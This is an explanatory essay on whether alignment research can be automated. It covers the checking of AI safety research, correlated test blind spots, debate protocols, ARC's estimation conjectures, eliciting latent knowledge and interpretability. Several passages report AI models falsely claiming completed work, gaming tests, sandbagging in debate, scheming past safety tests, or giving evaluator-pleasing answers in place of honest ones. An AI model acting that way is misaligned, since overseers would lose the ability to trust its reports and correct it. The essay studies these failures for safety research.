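Wentworth answered that a test helps only if the AI makes the suggestion. When he asks a model whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually check any idea it names. If it replies that the paper looks good, he can't check that nothing is missing. He had already seen models overlook a basic confusion in an explanation he gave them. He also expects models to summarise a paper as its authors do, even when the authors have misunderstood their own data. By default, he assumes that experimental machine learning papers don't measure what their authors think they measure.

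This is a serious gap in Carlsmith's argument, but researchers could measure part of it by giving a model papers with flaws that people discovered only after its training data ended, and counting how many flaws it finds. The result would show how often the model misses flaws that people eventually discover, but not how often it misses flaws that nobody has found.

Ryan Greenblatt, who joined the discussion, suggested a lower standard, under which the AI should raise the considerations it knows about or do nearly as well as human researchers. Carlsmith added that the same difficulty arises when a company asks an AI for a better model design, so it isn't a reason to think alignment research is harder to automate than other research. Wentworth roughly agreed, but doubted that current training methods would produce the necessary skill in any field. If companies need very different methods, he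 expects the resulting AI systems to differ in other surprising ways too. METR's finding that newer models design better evaluations is some evidence against his doubt about current methods.

### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues warn about a convincing but wrong assessment, without assuming that any agent is scheming. They distinguish this from an ordinary failure, in which agents and people can't find a way to align the next model. The developer would at least know about that failure and could stop.

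Their argument, published in May 2026, has four premises.

1. Nobody can measure the alignment of an advanced AI directly, so an assessment has to rely on proxies.
2. People make systematic errors when they judge what the proxies reveal and when they combine many pieces of evidence.
3. Errors in agents' research will be harder to spot than errors in people's research.
4. A wrong assessment could cause a catastrophe before later work corrects it.

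If all four hold, agents have to do these difficult tasks reliably the first time, and ordinary human feedback can't train them to do this because people may approve work that is wrong.

An agent has to make judgements about proxies early in the research. To test another model for bad behaviour, it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. Together these decisions determine whether the experiment is valid, even though each may look like a technical detail. Chen and colleagues fixed the evaluations in advance, which removes some of these decisions, but someone still has to choose the evaluations.

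The fourth premise concerns how science usually corrects itself. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. This long-lasting mistake did little damage, but an equally persistent one about the safety of a powerful AI could be disastrous.

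*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, applies the same reasoning to speed. Researchers who make AI more capable can often try something, observe the outcome and adjust. Alignment researchers may lack tasks whose outcomes they can safely observe. The note therefore raises the question of whether developers can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research, since automating it eventually may not be enough.

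This premise is most convincing for failures that appear only when a model has a real opportunity to do serious harm. Developers already learn about milder failures from limited releases and internal use. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues also asked how its account of research allows for serendipity and for adapting to new problems. Researchers sometimes find a mistake by chance while working on something else, and a simple model of papers feeding into an assessment leaves this out.

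### When several tests share a blind spot

Suppose three tests each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But if they share a blind spot and always miss the fault in the same cases, all three miss it 10% of the time, and the second and third tests add no protection.

The difference can matter a lot to a safety assessment. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is scheming, and that a model that isn't scheming always passes. If *m* is the chance that all three tests miss a scheming model, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a model that passed all three is scheming is

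0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8).

| Cause of the tests' misses | Chance that all three miss | Chance that a model that passed is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each test | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Half from a shared blind spot, half independent | 5% | 1.2% |
| Entirely from a shared blind spot | 10% | 2.4% |

An assessor who wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50 in the middle case and about 100 in the last case. Adding more tests of the same type wouldn't help much. In the middle case, even a hundred more tests with the same blind spot would leave a 5% chance of missing the fault.

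Comparing the tests two at a time might not reveal the problem. Suppose any two of them miss the same fault 1% of the time, as independence predicts, but the third fails whenever the other two do. All three would then miss the fault 1% of the time, ten times as often as the assessor expects. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of research papers can depend on one another in this way even when no two of them seem related.

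In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together the papers look reassuring, but they all assume the same theory of how an AI's persona shapes its behaviour. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Papers can also share errors because the agents have the same weights and training data, or because the human reviewers have the same biases. Shared errors can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

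Developers could simplify the problem by basing their assessment on a few important papers. They would then have to trust whoever chose the papers, and if an agent chose them, its judgement would be as hard to check as the original research. They could also combine different types of evidence, such as tests of behaviour and inspections of a model's internals. This helps only if the methods fail for different reasons, and someone would have to establish that too.

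### Whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot than people's

Human research also has errors and shared assumptions, so the case against automation depends heavily on the third premise. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for it, and the most persuasive is the effect of training. Training an agent on people's ratings of its research removes the kinds of mistakes they notice, so the remaining errors are increasingly the kinds that reviewers are worst at catching.

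Agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. For example, an agent could name a test file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. Reviewers can easily fix this if they notice it, but may not think to check. The other reasons are that agents resemble one another more than human researchers do, that they produce more work than people can review carefully, and that their arguments may eventually use concepts people can't follow.

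A single hidden flaw could also spread to many studies once agents invent their own measures of alignment.

There is good evidence that models make such errors, but less evidence that the errors are hard to spot. In 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Anyone can discover this by running the code, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The study in which experts overrated a language model's untested research ideas is more direct evidence of hard-to-spot errors, because the reviewers didn't see the weaknesses until someone had run the experiments.

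Agents are also easier to audit than people in some ways. A laboratory can record everything an agent does, rerun it from the same starting point, and assign many other agents to look for mistakes. It can't do any of this with a human researcher's thoughts. Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to study how far these advantages make up for the problems. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. The results would show which errors escape review, at least among those the first team thought to plant.

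### Who checks a safety method that an AI invented

A laboratory might try to judge an agent's results instead of its arguments. The agent would invent a new way of training safe AI, and the laboratory would test the resulting models. *Automation collapse*, a 2024 forum post that recruits for the AI Security Institute's Safety Cases team, argues that people would still have to establish that the method is safe.

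| Arrangement | The AI's contribution | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Human design | Fills in details | The design, and whether the details could compromise it |
| AI design with testing | Invents the safety method | Test results from the models it produces |
| AI design with full review | Invents the method and new experiments, and explains why they work | The method and the reasoning, as well as the results |

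If people rely on testing alone, they need a reason to believe the tests would catch any unsafe model the agent might produce. That reason has to cover the agent, the tools and data it can use, and the tests themselves. But a system that people have good reason to trust, with an AI filling in the details, is a human-designed safety method. In the post's terms, AI design with testing has "collapsed" into human design, so it needs the same written safety argument, preferably before the research begins.

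According to the post, anyone who trusts the tests because the agent has too few attempts to learn how to game them would still need to explain why the limit is strict enough. In the weak-to-strong study, for example, limits on submissions prevented gaming only when they were too strict to be practical.

The same collapse is harmless in formal mathematics because the reasons for trusting the proof-checking kernel don't depend on how the prover works. A commenter on the post says that every test needs an argument for why passing it establishes the property people care about. That argument may be trivial or very difficult. Nobody has an argument for an alignment test that is as strong as the one for the kernel.

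Despite the collapse, the AI can still speed up the work, but the post recommends checking whether a simpler scheme would do. If people can explain why an agent with a lot of freedom would find a model's faults, a similar explanation may apply to a scheme where people fix more of the structure. For example, they might train one model to rewrite situations until another misbehaves, instead of letting an agent design the whole investigation. Such a scheme is easier to analyse and secure, and it may work with weaker and cheaper models.

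Full review avoids the collapse, but it requires people to check unfamiliar reasoning. For example, an agent might try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request until one makes a model misbehave. The final wording may look natural but be so unlikely in practice that the misbehaviour is poor evidence that the model has bad intentions. Reviewers have to understand how the agent found the wording to recognise this.

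### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for work that people are bad at judging. The first is to train them on related tasks that are easier to grade and rely on generalisation. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also gets good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Both tasks seem to require understanding why models behave as they do.

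But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably grade the experiments the agent designs. They would need either the theory of generalisation that Pachocki says is missing or a better way to grade the difficult task.

Some people expect that training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will be enough for models to do research that is hard to check. They note that models already write well even though writing has no exact score. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at judging writing, so developers can train models directly on writing. METR's results on evaluation design are somewhat better evidence for generalisation, but METR's staff could tell good designs from bad ones, so the results don't show that skills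 carry over to tasks where experts' judgement is systematically wrong.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

The second approach is scalable oversight, which often works by dividing a difficult judgement into easier ones. For instance, two AIs might debate a claim until a person has to decide only one crucial point. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with using such methods for a safety assessment.

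Dividing a research task into parts may still leave some parts that are hard to judge. For example, one part might be judging how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to whether a new agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate any assessment that relied on the experiment. Dividing the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

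People also have to put the parts back together. This is easy when the conclusion follows logically from a few true statements. But in a safety assessment, each part produces a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another, so the assessment can be wrong even if every part is right. The example of the three tests shows this.

Safety engineers already have some tools for combining the evidence, such as Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which uncertain claims affect which others. But a network includes only the dependencies somebody has thought of.

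Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, then scoring those papers by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer dependencies to track. But the score would not expose an error shared by all the original papers, because a condensed version that repeated the error would still let the second agent predict their conclusions well.

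Researchers can test both approaches on problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that experts can judge but beginners can't, and research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. Carlsmith's second step includes very similar experiments, but he is more hopeful than they are that methods which succeed on such problems will also work on conceptual questions without a known answer.

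### Whether theory is easier to automate

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, is now trying another approach. In June 2026 he and others launched a non-profit, Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders come from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. They think the laboratories' experiments are unlikely to give people good reason for confidence before the laboratories train a superintelligence. They plan to combine experiments with theory and to automate much of the work.

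In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview about the new organisation, Irving says people can usually tell whether a model's work is good while the model remains below human ability. He expects this to change as models pass that level and increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

Reed, who interviewed Irving, reports that he believes theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate. Models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. The theory can be useful without a complete proof of safety. A proof that one family of methods faces a fundamental obstacle could persuade companies to abandon those methods or to slow down.

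The achievements of machine provers make it plausible that agents could prove conjectures that people have already stated well. But Carlsmith counts formalizing alignment concepts as conceptual research. For example, if agents proved many theorems from a poor definition of deception, the proofs would all be valid, but the theorems would all miss the same cases of deception.

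## Alignment problems that have exact statements

Some alignment researchers state their problems as theorems or conjectures, which machine provers can try to prove directly. How much a proof would contribute to a safe system depends on what the statement leaves out.

Two research programmes have gone furthest in stating alignment problems exactly. One studies debates between AIs in front of a human judge. The other, run by the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to predict a model's rare failures by analysing its internal workings.

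### Debate before a limited judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AIs on questions too hard for people to judge alone. Two AIs argue opposite sides, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the AI that won. Honesty should be the winning strategy if it is harder to lie than to expose a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a function in it gives a wrong result. The first AI traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes only one step, which calls a library, and the remaining disagreement is about which version of that library the company uses. A person can check the version without understanding the whole program.

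The 2018 proposal also described debate as a mathematical game. The judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and his co-authors proved that such a judge can still decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But their proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real AI might have the right answer but be unable to do the enormous calculation needed to defend it.

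### The doubly-efficient theorem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changed the debate game to require that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper represents human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers any question put to it. The debaters can consult the oracle freely, because a trained model can often predict what people would say, but the judge can consult it only a few times, because each of those questions takes up a person's time.

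In outline, the debate has three steps.

1. One debater writes out its reasoning in small steps, each of which depends on only a few earlier ones.
2. The other debater names a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the ones it depends on, asks a person if necessary, and decides who is right.

An honest opponent can find the one wrong step in a million-step argument by redoing the reasoning, and the judge has to check only that step. A dishonest opponent has no error to point to if every step is right. According to the theorem, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check any computation of polynomial length, under suitable assumptions. For example, people training a model to write contracts would have to read the same small number of sentences whether a contract had ten pages or a thousand.

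One assumption is that the debaters can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could check, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a key limitation. Another is that, if people's answers vary, the final result does not change much when the probabilities of those answers shift slightly. The right answer is also defined as the one that follows from the replies of the oracle, which represents human judgment. If people are wrong about something, even a perfect debate will reach their wrong answer.

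Irving announced a Lean version of the main theorem in November 2023. It proves that the honest side wins even when the judge's answers vary. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, the Lean version does not cover memory use and measures effort only by the number of oracle questions. It also changes the paper's condition on how much the result may depend on the judge's answers, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

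In the code, the oracle represents human judgment as a function that takes a question and returns yes or no with some probability. The Lean proof shows that the honest debater wins if people behave like this function, but only experiments can test whether they do.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out a full argument takes a lot of work. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how and why every piece of its code works. Recursive debate avoids this by having the first AI split its claim into smaller claims. The opponent challenges one of them, and they repeat the process until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. But a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it had come up in experiments.

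For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,633 is prime. It splits the claim into smaller ones: the number has no factor between 2 and 1,000, none between 1,001 and 2,000, and so on. The opponent should challenge the first smaller claim, because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

The opponent can find those factors because the number is small. If it had hundreds of digits, both debaters could still quickly check that it wasn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number. They would know that one of the smaller claims was false, but not which one. The honest debater would probably challenge a true claim and lose.

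### Debating with probabilities

The 2025 protocol deals with this problem by giving the two AIs different jobs.

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

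The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can do no better than pick at random, and will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. A dishonest prover therefore earns very little, and the estimator never has to find the flaw.

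An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ times the chance that any one subclaim is wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4%.

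A proof with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make its conclusion worthless. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might have Lean check mathematical subclaims and use debate only for fuzzier ones.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. In a recursive debate with five rounds and ten subclaims per round, an opponent that challenges claims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 (10⁵) debates. With a ρ of 4, the new protocol would need on the order of 1,000 (4⁵) debates to produce a useful training signal.

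The theorem is a long way from a training method. Its bound on the estimator's effort contains the factor 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because that requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

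### Which steps were proofs and which were new definitions

| Year | Change of definition | What people proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Debate becomes a game between two AIs with unlimited computing power | A limited judge can decide any problem in PSPACE |
| 2023 | An honest debater must win with limited work | A fixed number of human judgements is enough if the debaters write out their reasoning |
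| 2025 | One debater estimates probabilities, and an honest argument must be stable | An honest debater can win without writing out everything, but the proof contained an error |
| 2026 | A new definition of stability replaces the faulty one | A corrected version of the 2025 theorem |

The 2018 theorem is still true. Researchers moved on from it because unlimited computing power was a poor description of real AIs.

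The 2026 correction began with a faulty proof, much as in Lakatos's story about polyhedra. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to others, whereas the corrected one uses each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and joined the paper as authors. The acknowledgements also thank the proof assistant Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

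An agent could take up some of the remaining questions now. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether the estimator has to do so much work when ρ is fixed, and a prover could try to settle that. They also ask which real problems have stable arguments. That question is less exact because someone first has to decide how to describe an argument about a messy subject.

### What a proof about debate would leave out

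Debate also assumes that the two AIs are equally capable and that one has an incentive to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how a judge can sometimes check a single AI instead. An earlier theorem shows that this can't work for every computation, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the judge has to check them all. The paper therefore considers "robust" computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers is wrong.

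If a result stays the same when up to 1% of the answers are wrong, the AI has to falsify more than 1% of them to change it. A judge who checked 300 answers at random would miss all the false ones only about 5% of the time, since 0.99 to the power 300 is about 0.05. The real protocols are more complicated, partly because later questions can depend on earlier answers.

Robustness and stability help when mistakes are rare and scattered, but not when most people share the same wrong view. The 2025 paper's list of open problems includes systematic human error and the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims. Its guarantee also requires training to produce debaters that play close to their best, and a scheming model might lose on purpose. Even with a complete theory of debate, a claim that a particular model is safe would therefore need separate evidence about people and about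 training.

### Predicting failures too rare to observe

Suppose a developer has a detector that flags catastrophic outputs and wants to know how often a model would produce one. Running the model on random inputs works only if such outputs are fairly common. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the model's internals shows that the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. The developer could then estimate that chance with about three million samples, whereas observing such an output would take around 10¹⁸.

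ARC wants a general way to find and use structure like this, through heuristic arguments that give good reason to expect a result without proving it. People might not be able to understand these arguments, since one could be as large as the network itself. A program would read the argument and calculate the estimate.

ARC's central hypothesis, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Until someone defines the term exactly, a prover has no exact statement of the principle to work on.

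Other parts of the programme are ready for agents to work on. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) invites contestants to write an algorithm that estimates the average output of a random network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each. The contest has at least $100,000 in prizes, and anyone can test whether one algorithm beats another. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no goals or hidden plans to detect.

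Trained networks are much harder to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest trained model ARC's researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They failed to reach that understanding of a 432-parameter model despite substantial effort.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its confidence that explanations exist on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits so that different inputs always give different outputs.

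The strings are 3*n* bits long. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. In the smallest case, *n* is 1 and the strings have three bits. Four of the eight possible inputs end in 0, and for the coincidence to hold, all four must produce outputs ending in 1. A random scrambling does this one time in 70. A circuit that flips every bit always does it, because it turns every final 0 into a 1.

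The property is far less likely to hold by chance when *n* is larger. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of such outputs is about 1,000, and the chance of getting none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that produces none almost certainly has some structure that explains why.

According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a short hint. Every circuit with the property has a hint that makes the program accept, but 99% of random circuits have no such hint.

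ARC discarded earlier versions of the statement. The first was about circuits that always output 1, but a checker could recognise those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Many random circuits also give the same output on every input, so the coincidence wasn't surprising. A prover might have revealed the first fault by finding a proof too easily, but someone would still have had to notice that the proof had nothing to do with explanations.

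An agent could start work on the current version of the conjecture today but might never settle it. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. Disproving it would also be extremely hard. The conjecture would follow if P equalled NP, so a disproof would show that P and NP differ, which would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems. Researchers might still disprove it under some widely accepted assumption, or find a checking program that seems to work.

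People have made some progress on related questions. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out when wide random networks have nearly independent outputs, and proposes such networks as a new setting for the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption.

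A proof would give only limited help with safety. It would show that suitable hints exist for a type of circuit, but not how to find them for a trained network. ARC also acknowledges that a hint could satisfy the checker without describing the circuit's structure in any natural way.

### An AI disproves one of ARC's conjectures

Since "mechanistic" had no exact definition, ARC looked for a formal substitute. With *t* random samples, the average squared error of an estimate is proportional to 1/*t*. The sum of these errors over every *t* is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its total stays finite. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with a finite total, and might have found mechanistic ones.

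Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample showing that it isn't always possible to find an estimator with finite cumulative squared error. ARC had worked on the topic for around six months and was about to release a paper. Its researchers had found such estimators for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula. They verified the counterexample in Lean and concluded that it poses a fundamental obstacle and doesn't just exploit the wording of the problem.

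The model disproved only a version of the conjecture that counts queries. Extending the result to the main version, which counts computation, may require an extra assumption, so Hilton and colleagues call the main version "very likely false". The result does not disprove the matching sampling principle.

The formal substitute also had a fault unrelated to the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly instead of choosing them at random, often have finite totals too, but they aren't mechanistic. An AI told to search for methods with finite totals could have returned one of these and met the stated goal without helping ARC.

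ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now consider this a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. The episode supports Irving's view that theory is unusually easy to automate, at least once someone has stated the problem. The researchers still have to define "mechanistic", which was their original problem.

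Agents have also formalised mathematics for use in alignment theory. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution used them to formalise the resolution of singularities, a major theorem in algebraic geometry that the organisation needs for its research on how networks generalise. A researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, and an orchestrator agent then directed other agents to carry it out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model use and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The theorem was already known, but Resolution has begun using the formal version to extend parts of its learning theory.

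### Where more labour would be enough

Several of these problems are execution-limited: improving the estimators in ARC's contest, finding the least work an estimator must do in a debate, and formalizing known learning theory. ARC's stronger conjecture was also execution-limited until the OpenAI model disproved it. The no-coincidence conjecture has an exact statement too, but it might remain unsettled however much labour goes into it.

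Execution is not the only limit on the larger goals. Debate becomes a mathematical problem once human judgement is the standard of truth, but that leaves out what to do when people are wrong. ARC's plan has a similar gap. Winer says that, besides estimators, the plan needs a way to handle real-world inputs and "something to align to", meaning a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are. Without a good scoring function, even a perfect estimator could only predict how often a flawed detector would flag the model's outputs. Neyman and colleagues warn that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

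In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, says its plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is hiring someone to automate ARC's technical work as quickly as possible, but warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop".

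## Alignment problems whose terms are unsettled

Researchers who work on debate or heuristic arguments can give an agent an exact statement to prove, even if a proof would leave much of the problem unsolved. Researchers still disagree about what would count as a solution to four other problems: getting a model to report what it knows, explaining how a model works inside, finding out whether a model is scheming, and building an agent that accepts correction. People have proposed definitions or tests for all four, and agents can already work on some of the tests.

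### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a vault that guards a diamond to explain the problem of getting a model to report what it knows (ELK). An AI controls the vault's sensors and machines. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video. A plan that leaves a convincing fake in the diamond's place looks as good to them as one that stops a thief.

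The predictor could not have forecast the video without somehow taking the fake into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They describe two reporters that training might produce.

- The **direct translator** takes the predictor's own account of events and puts it into human terms.
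- The **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Suppose people label 1,000 training cases, all simple enough for them to get right. The direct translator and the human simulator both answer all 1,000 correctly, so their training scores are identical. If people instead mislabel ten of the cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990, so the errors favour the wrong reporter. The two would disagree about a fake good enough to fool people, but nobody can label such a case correctly by watching the video.

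### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gives a clearly wrong answer even though it understands the question and knows the answer is wrong. The builder can reply that the breaker's world is implausible.

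| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on cases that people can judge | The human simulator scores just as well |
| Have one person run the vault, try to fool the others, and label the result | A reporter could reason as well as anyone can with human concepts, which would expose any trick a person can think of |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more science before they write the labels | Training a network may be a cheaper way to gain some knowledge than explaining it to people, so the predictor could still know things they don't |
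| Search for the account of the world that gives the best predictions, and have people adopt it | The best account may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could not use it to answer the question |

Christiano and colleagues call the last difficulty ontology mismatch. A predictor might represent the room as a list of what is at each point in space, and a short program could translate that list into "the diamond is in the vault". Nobody knows how to recognise the right translation when the predictor's concepts are much stranger.

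In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited the public to propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC said at the time that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

Agents could act as both builder and breaker, but they would probably be better breakers. An OpenAI model has already found a counterexample to one of ARC's formal conjectures. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a broader trial in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. The agents checked one another's work reliably when they could run the code, but had few new ideas.

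The agents in that trial could test almost every result by running a program, but Christiano and colleagues' game has no such test. They usually leave proposals and counterexamples informal, as mathematicians do with proofs they expect to be able to formalize, and they decide by argument whether a breaker's world is plausible. Agents could play thousands of rounds in a day, but someone would have to judge who had won each one.

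### A theorem about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proposed an exact definition of the problem. It represents the world as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and the model's beliefs as a second diagram with the same variables. An answer is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it gives the value the model considers most probable. For example, a model that reads weather reports might honestly say there is no wind because it doesn't know that the wind gauge has jammed.

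They then prove a general version of the vault problem. Suppose an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favour any one fully capable agent over another. The method may then produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would approve, even when the agent believes something else. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will do this.

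The first result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but dishonesty may still be unlikely, because ordinary training favours some networks over others and might happen to favour the direct translator. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals instead of only rewarding its answers.

A prover could work on this version of ELK, but it leaves out the difficulty that stopped Christiano and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They say it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question concerned something the model does not represent.

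*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to avoid the need for a translation. It proposes finding the usual reason the predictor expects to see a diamond, which is that the diamond is there, and raising an alarm when the predictor expects to see one for some other reason. This requires a way to tell when two predictions have the same reason, and finding one is an aim of ARC's research on heuristic arguments.

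Agents already have a simpler version of this problem to practise on. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model acted as if it knew the user was a woman but denied it. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Anyone can score the guesses because the researchers planted the secrets. However, each secret came from a single round of extra training and was easy to put into words, so success is only weak evidence that an auditor could uncover knowledge that a model acquired on its own and that people have no words for.

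### Which parts of a network to explain

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by taking the network apart, so they need to decide what the parts are. Each layer has thousands of small units called neurons, which respond more or less strongly to a given input. Neurons are the obvious choice, but Anthropic (2023) considered them an unnatural unit for people to study because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

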